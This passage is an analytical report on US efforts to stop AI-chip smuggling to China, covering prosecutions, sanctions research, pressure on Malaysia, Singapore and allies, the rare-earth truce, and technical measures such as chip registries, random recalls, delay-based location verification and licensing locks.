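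Nearly all of that comes from the Super Micro case. Without it, the charges cover only about 2 to 4 per cent of the remaining trade, which is probably closer to the risk an ordinary broker has faced so far. The calculation is crude because it leaves out smaller cases, counts people who may be acquitted, and uses Epoch AI's total, which itself depends partly on the Super Micro allegations. Using Epoch AI's lower limit of 290,000 would more than double the percentages.

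The share will also grow, because investigations take time. Lui was arrested about two years after most of the shipments in his indictment, and more cases from 2024 and 2025 will probably follow.

The earlier model put the break-even risk of conviction at about one in four for a smuggler whom investigators find only after the sale. An ordinary broker's risk would have to rise at least sixfold to reach that level. At a 4 per cent risk and a profit of $4 million per shipment, a conviction would have to be as bad for him as losing $100 million per shipment to offset the profit. No court can collect such a sum from a small broker. If the threat of prosecution deters such brokers, it is because they fear prison far more than the odds justify or because they overestimate the odds.

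Brokers may well overestimate the odds of being caught, because the Justice Department publicises its cases heavily and Nvidia responded to Lui's arrest by calling smuggling "a losing proposition", as quoted by NDTV Profit.

### People who never appear in court

Court files don't include people who were deterred by the threat of punishment. If a hundred traders read about the Houston case and turned away their Chinese customers, the records would be the same as if none had. Zheng's failed orders are a partial exception, but they came to light only because he and his partners allegedly kept trying.

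The smugglers in the court records are also unrepresentative. All but one of the sixteen American defendants lived in the United States or were there when agents arrested them. Brokers who never leave China or Malaysia are much less likely to be charged, so the records overstate Americans' role in the trade. They probably also overrepresent careless people, who wrote down what they were doing.

A rise in prosecutions also does not show whether smuggling is increasing or decreasing. Prosecutions rose in 2026, which could mean that there was more smuggling, that investigators had improved, or that they had completed cases about smuggling from two years earlier. To test whether arrests deter smugglers, a researcher could check the price of smuggled servers in China in the weeks after each arrest. If brokers had left the trade, the price should have risen.

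## Pressure on governments: sanctions studies and disputes over chips

Prosecutors can imprison a broker, but the United States has to bargain with Malaysia to get its data centres inspected and with the Netherlands to stop sales of chipmaking machines to China. It usually does this by threatening trade penalties or offering trade benefits. Researchers have studied hundreds of attempts at economic pressure, but they disagree widely about how many worked. These attempts resemble the chip disputes more closely than bombing campaigns do.

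### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, has the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. The 1990 edition covers 115 cases since the First World War and counts 40 of them, about a third, as successes. The 2007 edition, written with Barbara Oegg, covers 204 cases and finds a success rate of 34 per cent.

They gave each case two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sender wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two:

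success score = policy result × contribution of sanctions

A score of 9 or more counts as a success. A partial result (3) to which sanctions contributed substantially (3) scores 9 and is counted, but a complete result (4) to which they contributed only a little (2) scores 8 and is not.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only 5, which reduced the success rate to 4 per cent. He counted a case as a success if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible. He thought that military force had settled 18 of the other cases and that the target had never conceded in 8. Another 6 were trade disputes, and 3 were too unclear to judge.

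Elliott replied in 1998 that she and her co-authors had never claimed that sanctions achieved results alone. They had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, while Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace force. This difference explains most of the gap between their success rates. Restoring the 18 cases involving force raises Pape's rate to 20 per cent, while restoring only the 6 trade disputes leaves it below 10 per cent.

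Though few, those 6 disputes matter for chips. Pape left them out because he defined "sanctions" as pressure over political behaviour, not over the terms of trade. Washington's demand that Malaysia control shipments of servers involves both, so his 4 per cent figure is a poor forecast of its outcome.

The size of the demand also affects the result. In the 2007 edition, sanctions succeeded in 22 of 43 attempts to win a modest policy change, but in only 4 of 19 attempts to stop a military adventure. Hufbauer and his colleagues also found that friendly governments gave in more often than hostile ones.

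Both counts mostly leave out threats that worked before anyone imposed sanctions, the same selection effect that distorts the record of bombing. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner studied American cases and found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, and that targets conceded more in these than in disputes where the United States carried out its threat. A later database by Clifton Morgan and colleagues includes threats among its 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. But many of the cases are trade disputes, so part of any higher success rate comes from counting smaller cases.

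This evidence suggests that a transit country or an ally will often agree to a modest request, sometimes before Washington has punished anyone. China will probably be much harder to sway.

### Malaysia

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted his government to "monitor every shipment" of Nvidia chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Reportedly Pushing Malaysia to Watch for Illegal Exports of US Chips* (2025). In early July, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict sales of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand, and President Trump announced a 25 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods. On 14 July Malaysia began requiring a permit for anyone moving high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country. The requirement took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

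The timing makes American pressure the most likely explanation, and a Reuters report, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), states it as fact. MIDF, a Malaysian investment bank, wrote at the time that it hoped the rule would "placate the US", as quoted in The Sun Malaysia's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*. MIDF also expected "zero impact" on data centres in Malaysia, because the permit applies only to chips leaving the country. Malaysia had made a concession to Washington that did Malaysia little harm, and Chinese companies could keep renting there.

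Whether this counts as a success depends on the scoring. Under Hufbauer's method, a policy result of 3 would score 9, a success, if American pressure contributed substantially, but only 6, a failure, if its contribution was minor. Pape would look for a more credible explanation than pressure, and it is hard to think of one, but he might not accept a permit rule as a significant part of what Washington wanted.

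Malaysia acted again in November 2026, after the scandal over Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive. On 10 November the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there was no credible evidence on which to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Between those two statements, he announced plans for a law that would make data centres disclose who operates them, where they are and how many AI chips they bring in.

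Investors as well as officials were pushing the government to act that week. YTL Power's shares lost an eighth of their value in a few days, as investors feared that its data-centre arm was exposed to Megaspeed. Malaysia was also expecting new American controls. By 25 November a finance minister had told Bloomberg TV "We will comply", and the government had promised to tell operators not to serve the blacklisted companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

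Malaysia has so far promised more than it has changed. The data-centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027, and the disclosure duty will cover only chips under American controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The trade ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Data centres and cloud projects made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so the government has good reason both to keep its American chips and to avoid learning too much about the data centres' customers.

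### Singapore

Singaporean minister Tan See Leng told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that the country had no legal duty to enforce another state's unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. Later that month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, alleging that the men had lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers.

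In July 2026 prosecutors in the case also charged four companies, and police froze the sale of a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. In November prosecutors charged a fifth person and two more companies in connection with 917 servers worth more than 100 million US dollars, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. No court has convicted any of them.

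American pressure may have led to the first charges, although Singapore's home affairs minister said the investigation began with an anonymous tip that did not come from any government, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. Members of Congress had named Singapore in a January 2025 letter urging strict licensing for countries that did not crack down on shipments to China.

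The Megaspeed investigation is also hard to explain simply as a response to pressure. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Singapore opened the investigation in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested in the company. Singapore then asked for American help with Megaspeed's declarations and got little, especially from Super Micro. Washington was criticising Singapore for doing too little while the two governments investigated the same company separately.

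Singapore had its own reasons to act. Tan told Parliament that it was in the national interest to "secure access to leading edge technology", and a trading hub loses business if suppliers stop trusting its companies. But a government that fears losing its chip supply may prosecute smugglers before anyone threatens it, leaving no threat on record.

Singapore has not changed its legal position, but it has begun to cooperate more openly with the United States. In June 2025 it let BIS inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce American controls, but said it was helping to design "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

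### The threat to restrict imports

Along with licence requirements, the November 2026 rule included a new threat against countries that tolerate evasion. The Commerce Department will look for such countries and consider measures against them, including limits on what they can sell to the United States, according to Asianet Newsable. Import limits would only punish a country, whereas refusing it chips would also deny it supply.

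This threat can't explain most of what the two governments did, because the permit rule, Singapore's prosecutions and Malaysia's disclosure plan all came before Washington announced its rule on 16 November. Private warnings may have come sooner, but nobody has reported any. Malaysia's later promise to comply could be a response to the import threat or to the need for licences, which depend partly on a country's cooperation.

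Schelling's condition that a target must be spared if it gives in is also a problem here. Malaysia had a permit rule and Singapore had prosecutions under way, yet Washington put both on its list of five risky countries. It can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A government that is not yet on the list may conclude that cooperation is the best way to stay off it, or that cooperation did not help Malaysia. Approving Malaysian licences quickly would do more than another threat to show that cooperation helps.

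### The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan

Washington wanted more from its allies, because they make the machines and chips that China can't easily replace. In 2019, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that a White House official had told Dutch diplomats that good allies don't sell such equipment to China, and that the machines needed American parts, which Washington could withhold.

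In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China without waiting for its allies. American companies lost sales that Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make, so Washington had a strong reason to press for matching controls. The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which are an older type than its extreme-ultraviolet machines. Neither government named China as the target.

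Washington's main leverage is its claim to control foreign goods made with American technology. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that the rules of December 2024 extended this claim to more foreign-made chip tools. For some tools, even a tiny American component was enough. The rules made exceptions for companies based in allied countries, so an ally with similar controls could continue to make its own export decisions.

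A Dutch decision in September 2024 shows how much it can matter to a government to issue export licences itself. BIS had claimed authority over some of ASML's older immersion machines, and the Netherlands began requiring its own licences to export them. The change may have made little difference to which machines reached China, but ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington.

Some Dutch officials probably wanted the controls even without pressure, because Dutch intelligence agencies had called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security. The Japanese and Dutch restrictions also influenced US policy. BIS's 2023 list of equipment was apparently an attempt to match them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

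China was pressing the same allies not to add restrictions. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe retaliation if it tightened its controls further, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

American law affected Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, before Taiwan's government changed its own rules. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after BIS extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. Taiwan's government did not put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list until June 2025, and it began prosecuting chip smugglers the following year.

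TSMC also received an American grant of up to $6.6 billion to build factories in Arizona, but no public document ties it to export controls. The November 2026 rule offers a clearer inducement. Holland & Knight point out that Taiwanese chip designers can qualify for "authorized" status, which eases the controls on having their chips made, while Israeli designers can't. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers suspended some shipments to China after the rule came out.

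The allies' record fits the finding that friends concede more often than enemies. Their willingness to concede also depends on Washington keeping to its own policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American reversals leave the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan unable to plan. Washington is in an awkward position when it asks ASML to give up sales to China but lets Nvidia apply to sell H200s there.

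### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

China can punish the United States too, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In December 2024, just after a new round of American chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms companies use. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

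The largest clash came that autumn. On 29 September 2025, BIS put its Affiliates Rule into force. Until then, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could usually buy controlled goods if it was not itself listed. The new rule covered any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes were added together, so the rule covered a company owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 20 per cent by another.

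On 9 October China announced far wider controls on rare earths. They covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). China copied the American method of claiming control over goods made abroad. Trump replied by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

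Trump and Xi Jinping settled the matter in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November in exchange for China pausing its October controls, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The rule had been in force for six weeks. The licence requirement of April 2025 stayed in place.

Both governments extended the pause in November 2026. BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027 but has neither repealed nor changed it, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). China extended its pause on the October controls to the same date. It also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

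| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | New controls on chip tools and memory | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs, stops H20 sales | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| June–July 2025 | Eases limits on chip-design software, allows H20 sales | Agrees to speed up rare-earth licences |
| September–October 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Much wider rare-earth controls |
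| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule | Suspends the October controls and the December 2024 ban |
| November 2026 | Extends the suspension, restricts remote access to chips | Extends both suspensions |

The Dutch government was caught between the United States and China. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, belonged to a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule applied to it. The Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia on 30 September 2025, the day after the rule took effect. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and said it feared Nexperia's owner would move technology to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers began to run short of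 parts, and in November the Dutch suspended the order.

### Chip sales as a bargaining counter

The US government has also used the chips themselves in trade talks. When it let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of an agreement on rare-earth magnets. That December, Trump announced on social media that he had told Xi he would allow H200 sales. The offer became the January 2026 licensing policy, which was accompanied by a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign buyers, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

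Using chip controls as a bargaining counter conflicts with using them to deny supply. The controls work best at denying supply if Chinese companies expect them to last, but they are useful in negotiations only if Beijing believes Washington will remove them. Each relaxation gives the next Chinese negotiator a reason to ask for more and Chinese buyers a reason to wait.

The two sides' concessions also differ in how long they last. A chip that China receives while relations are good keeps working for years, but China can end its pause on rare earth restrictions in a day. American companies can use the pause to stockpile minerals and look for other suppliers, so the United States gets some lasting benefit. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and Beijing has renewed the pause for only two months.

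### Two readings of the truce

One reading of these events is that China can punish the United States too, so Washington can tighten its controls only as far as it can withstand retaliation. BIS had presented the Affiliates Rule as a way to close a serious loophole, but the US government gave it up within six weeks, after China threatened industries unrelated to the rule. That outcome is unsurprising given the record of sanctions, because China's demand was modest. It asked for a pause in a new rule that American exporters disliked anyway. The chip controls stayed in place, and after Busan Trump still refused to sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

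China's concessions can also be read as a sign of how much it values the chips. Beijing put aside its strongest economic weapon for a year to restore its companies' access to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese negotiators also wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own AI chips.

The second reading is harder to reconcile with Beijing's actions on finished chips. It told its largest technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia, and few H200s arrived after Washington approved them. The Affiliates Rule also covered every kind of controlled good, from aircraft parts to machine tools, so China's willingness to make concessions to get it suspended is weak evidence about AI chips in particular. China may want memory and chipmaking tools, which would help it make its own chips, more than it wants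 processors that would keep it dependent on Nvidia. That would fit the earlier point that a government can gain from failed resistance if the effort leaves it with its own industry.

The first reading has better support, because the exchange of one suspension for the other is public and the two have moved together since. But Trump had threatened a 100 per cent tariff before the deal, so China was also under pressure. Each side may have backed down because of what the other could still do.

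The terms of the deal don't settle the question, because the two governments traded many things at once. The Busan agreement also covered tariffs linked to fentanyl, fees on ships and Chinese purchases of soybeans. Suppose the Affiliates Rule does China 30 units of harm, a tariff does 50, and China values its mineral controls at 60. China gains 20 by giving up the controls in return for relief from both. It would accept the same deal if the rule did no harm and the tariff did 61. Outsiders see only the whole deal, so they can't work out what China would have given up for any one part.

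Officials' explanations don't help much. Lutnick had a political reason to describe the H20 sales as part of a bargain, because members of Congress were criticising the sales. Malaysian ministers have reason to present their permit rule as their own policy, as Dutch ministers do with Nexperia. Requests that governments refused in private usually leave no trace.

China's response to the November 2026 rule is just as hard to interpret. Its commerce ministry condemned the limits on remote access and hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. But eight days after Washington announced the rule, the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Beijing may care less about rented chips than Washington supposes, or it may care a great deal and be saving its leverage for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, due in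 Miami in mid-December.

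## Technical controls on chips already sold

The United States needs Malaysia's help partly because American officials lose track of a chip once a distributor has sold it. If they could check where the chip was, or stop it from working where it isn't allowed, they could keep denying it to China after export and would depend less on other governments.

Two studies from 2026 compared technical controls on chips already sold. Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS, exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by how close engineers are to having them ready.

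| Control | Readiness (Ansari) | Ability to detect violations (Avellar and Grunewald) |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | High |
| Live video inspection | Not rated | Medium |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | Not rated | High |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | Not rated |
| Location from signal delays, using software | Near-term | High |
| Licences and off-switches built into the chip | Needs research | Not rated |
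| Remote disabling | Needs research, politically speculative | Not rated |

Neither study tested the controls it rated. Ansari drew the ratings from published literature, and Avellar and Grunewald describe theirs as their own judgement. Their rating of "high" for signal delays seems generous, since their paper lists several ways to defeat the method.

### Registries, inspections and recalls

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also needs to know how many should be there, and export filings alone don't show that. BIS already requires data centres with a standing authorisation to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and it could extend these requirements to others. Avellar and Grunewald also propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Recording the first sale would be easy, but later sales are harder to follow, and a smuggler's front company would falsely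 report that it still had the chip.

Somebody therefore has to check the equipment, and after the replica servers in the Super Micro case, inspectors can't rely on labels. They should switch the equipment on and electronically verify the identity of a sample of chips. Inspecting by live video costs less than a visit, and an auditor can tell an employee with a camera to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute recorded or AI-generated footage.

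BIS could also bring the chips to the inspector. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, too little time to fetch them back from China. Suppose a tenth of a data centre's chips have gone missing and BIS recalls 20. The chance that at least one missing chip is among them is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

Avellar and Grunewald think recalls would hardly burden owners. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, or about five chips. At that rate, though, a recall of 20 chips would equal about four years of normal replacements for the centre, compared with about two weeks' worth for an operator with 100,000 chips. Recalls therefore suit large data centres much better than small ones, and nobody has yet tried them on AI chips.

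### Measuring distance with a signal

An inspector sees a data centre on one day, whereas a signal can check a chip every hour. The most developed proposal measures how long the chip takes to answer:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
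3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

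maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the landmark if the signal travels through optical fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond. If the owner might be using radio, which travels at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 km. The island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore shows that the chip is not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Each landmark that gets a reply gives a circle around it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

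A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. A round trip of 60 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the landmark in Singapore, and Beijing is also within that range. The chip could be right beside the landmark if its traffic took a roundabout route or its owner delayed the reply. IAPS found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took an average of 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An owner can always make a chip look further away than it is, but not closer, because no signal can travel faster than light.

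Delay can therefore prove that a chip is near Singapore but not, by itself, that it is in China. A workable rule would require the owner to show that the chip is where it should be, and treat a slow reply or silence as a reason to investigate. But IAPS expects that with the stricter radio limit, perhaps more than half of honest owners' checks would fail, even when the chip is fairly close to a landmark.

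Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals often don't reach inside data centres, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200.

### What researchers have tested

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, located two rented Nvidia processors using a public network of measuring devices around the world. For a B200, 169 devices answered. The researchers discarded one physically impossible reading. The rest placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. An older V100, which was further from the nearest device, was placed within 270 km.

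The result depends heavily on having landmarks nearby. In another test, the researchers measured delays from a rented machine in Sofia to 30 distant servers. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and they couldn't rule out Reykjavik as the machine's location.

This is good evidence that ordinary internet delays can place a cooperative machine in roughly the right area. It is weak evidence that they would expose smugglers, because nobody was trying to cheat. In the B200 test, the timed replies came from the server's network port, not the chip, so a local computer could have answered for a chip somewhere else.

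The secret key is supposed to prevent that trick. A decoy in Singapore can't sign the challenge itself, and passing it on to a chip in China takes time. But if the owner extracts the key with laboratory equipment, the decoy can answer at once. Nvidia did not design its current key protection to withstand an owner with such equipment.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips without the key. Their program makes the processing units inside a chip race to update a counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units finish, giving each chip a recognisable pattern. In 480 runs on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time.

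The researchers tested a way to identify chips but not to locate them, and the two checks don't yet work together. Each run of the identity test takes about 2.9 seconds. A 1 per cent variation in that time would be 29 milliseconds, which would make the chip's location uncertain by 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner could hide a chip's move in such variation or speed up the program to gain time. They also haven't yet shown that the patterns stay stable over a chip's life or are distinct enough to tell thousands of chips apart.

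Owners can also cheat methods that estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of the speed of light. These methods are more precise, but a private fibre line can make a chip appear closer than it is. An attacker could instead break into the landmarks. IAPS cites a study in which attackers who controlled a third of them shifted a machine's apparent location by about 700 km. A state could carry out such attacks, but a small broker would struggle to keep them up for thousands of chips.

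### Chips that need permission to run

A smuggled chip keeps working even if it does not respond to a landmark server's location check. Engineers have proposed a stronger control, in which the chip stops working unless someone keeps renewing its licence.

Ansari describes a licensing lock designed by James Petrie. The chip generates a random number, and a licensing authority signs a message that contains the number and grants a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits, runs until it has used up the allowance, then stops working unless it gets a new licence. Petrie would scatter thousands of these locks across the chip so that an attacker couldn't defeat the system by removing one. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such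 small circuits leave enough room for defences against attacks that manipulate the chip's voltage or read its secrets from its power use.

A similar proposal from RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so licensing hardware is commercially possible. But those customers had far less reason to break the lock than a company that has smuggled $100 million worth of servers.

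Nobody has publicly demonstrated an AI chip with a lock that can resist a determined owner. According to one estimate that Ansari cites, developing such chips would take 18 months to four years, and they would take another four years to become widespread. Counting from 2026, they would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest. The locks would not affect unlocked chips already in China.

Ansari argues that the locks need not be perfect, because a state laboratory could cut open and alter one chip, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. The argument is persuasive for physical attacks but less so for flaws in the licensing software, because once someone finds a flaw, every owner can use it.

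### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

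The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers report credible information about diversion. The committee's text is looser on location than a House summary in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which says the act requires location verification. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require some "chip security mechanism" on exported chips and counts periodic audits as one. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says the bill doesn't force anyone to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that the commerce secretary can waive parts of it. By Eastland's account, the final bill still lets Commerce choose between tracking and inventory monitoring.

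Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. But the wording doesn't prevent Commerce from ordering surprise visits. The law's effect will depend mostly on what Commerce requires.

### Nvidia's location software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but he has nothing in writing. By December 2025, Nvidia had shown customers its own optional tracking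 program, which estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

That program is part of Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for managing data centres. In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced a broader requirement for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. They must use the software to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports.

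TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who refuses. Even if all of those chips were B200s, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The customer installs the software, so a smuggler can leave it off. The software will help most if Nvidia compares the chips that report with the chips it sold and asks about those that don't report. It also can't show who is using a chip, so a server in Johor passes the test even when a Chinese company is renting it.

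Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking rentals by auditing cloud companies' logs and bills. An auditor would calculate the total computation done for each customer by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and their average utilisation. If the companies also pooled their records, the audits could expose a customer that split its rentals among several of them to stay under the limit in the November rule.

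### Objections from owners, sellers and Beijing

Cost is the weakest objection. IAPS expected a software system to cost under $1 million for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the landmarks at up to $12.5 million a year, which is still only the price of about 600 smuggled chips.

Practical difficulties are more serious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists false alarms, attacks that overwhelm the landmarks and the problem of checking millions of chips as open questions. Some secure data centres have no internet connection, so their chips can't respond to landmarks and the centres would need inspections instead.

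Delay measurements are usually too coarse to reveal much private information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a chip could measure its own distance from a landmark and prove that it was in a permitted area without revealing its position. This requires better protected hardware than today's chips have.

The industry also fears losing exports. Three companies that sell location technology answered in a letter to Congress that reliable checks would bring faster licences and bigger orders, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. The companies acknowledged that they would profit from the law. Their argument is plausible for Malaysia, where the alternative may be a refused licence, but no one has shown that tracked chips sell better.

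Buyers worry more about a hidden off-switch. In July 2025, soon after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such back doors. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Beijing has raised the same suspicion about location features.

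Security specialists say engineers can make a chip's location measurable without adding a remote off switch. A foreign government can't easily confirm from outside the chip that the switch is absent, however, and some American proposals ask for both features. Buyers would be right to worry about chips that need a licence to keep running, since a dispute with Washington could stop a country's data centres. One proposal would require several governments to agree before a chip lost its licence, but nobody has worked out the details. Until someone does, remote disabling gives buyers a good reason to choose Huawei.

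### What officials could do with the information

Finding a missing chip makes punishment more likely, which seems to deter violations better than making it more severe. A registry would list the last lawful owner, so investigators would know whom to question. BIS could also penalise an owner who can't account for a chip, without proving that it reached China. A shell company would still disappear, but its supplier would learn of the problem sooner.

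Early detection can also cut off supply without any lock on the chip. Suppose a front company orders 100 servers a month and sends them all to China. An inspector who comes after a year finds 1,200 missing. If the supplier notices after two months that none of the servers has reported its location, it can stop shipping after 200. Nvidia has restricted supply before, removing half the Asian companies from its list of approved buyers after the largest American smuggling indictment, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

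The front company could claim that the servers were still switched off in a warehouse, where location software can't detect them. A deadline for switching them on would limit how long the company could use that excuse, and an inspector could visit the warehouse. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues more generally that location data would help BIS decide where to send its few inspectors.

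Remote disabling would let an enforcer deny violators the use of their chips as soon as it detected a violation, but a mistake could shut down an honest company. IAPS suggests the milder response of slowing the links between suspect chips until the owner explains where they are. That would hamper the training of a large model, and a false alarm would slow an honest owner's data centre rather than shut it down.

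## Attacks on chip plants and data centres

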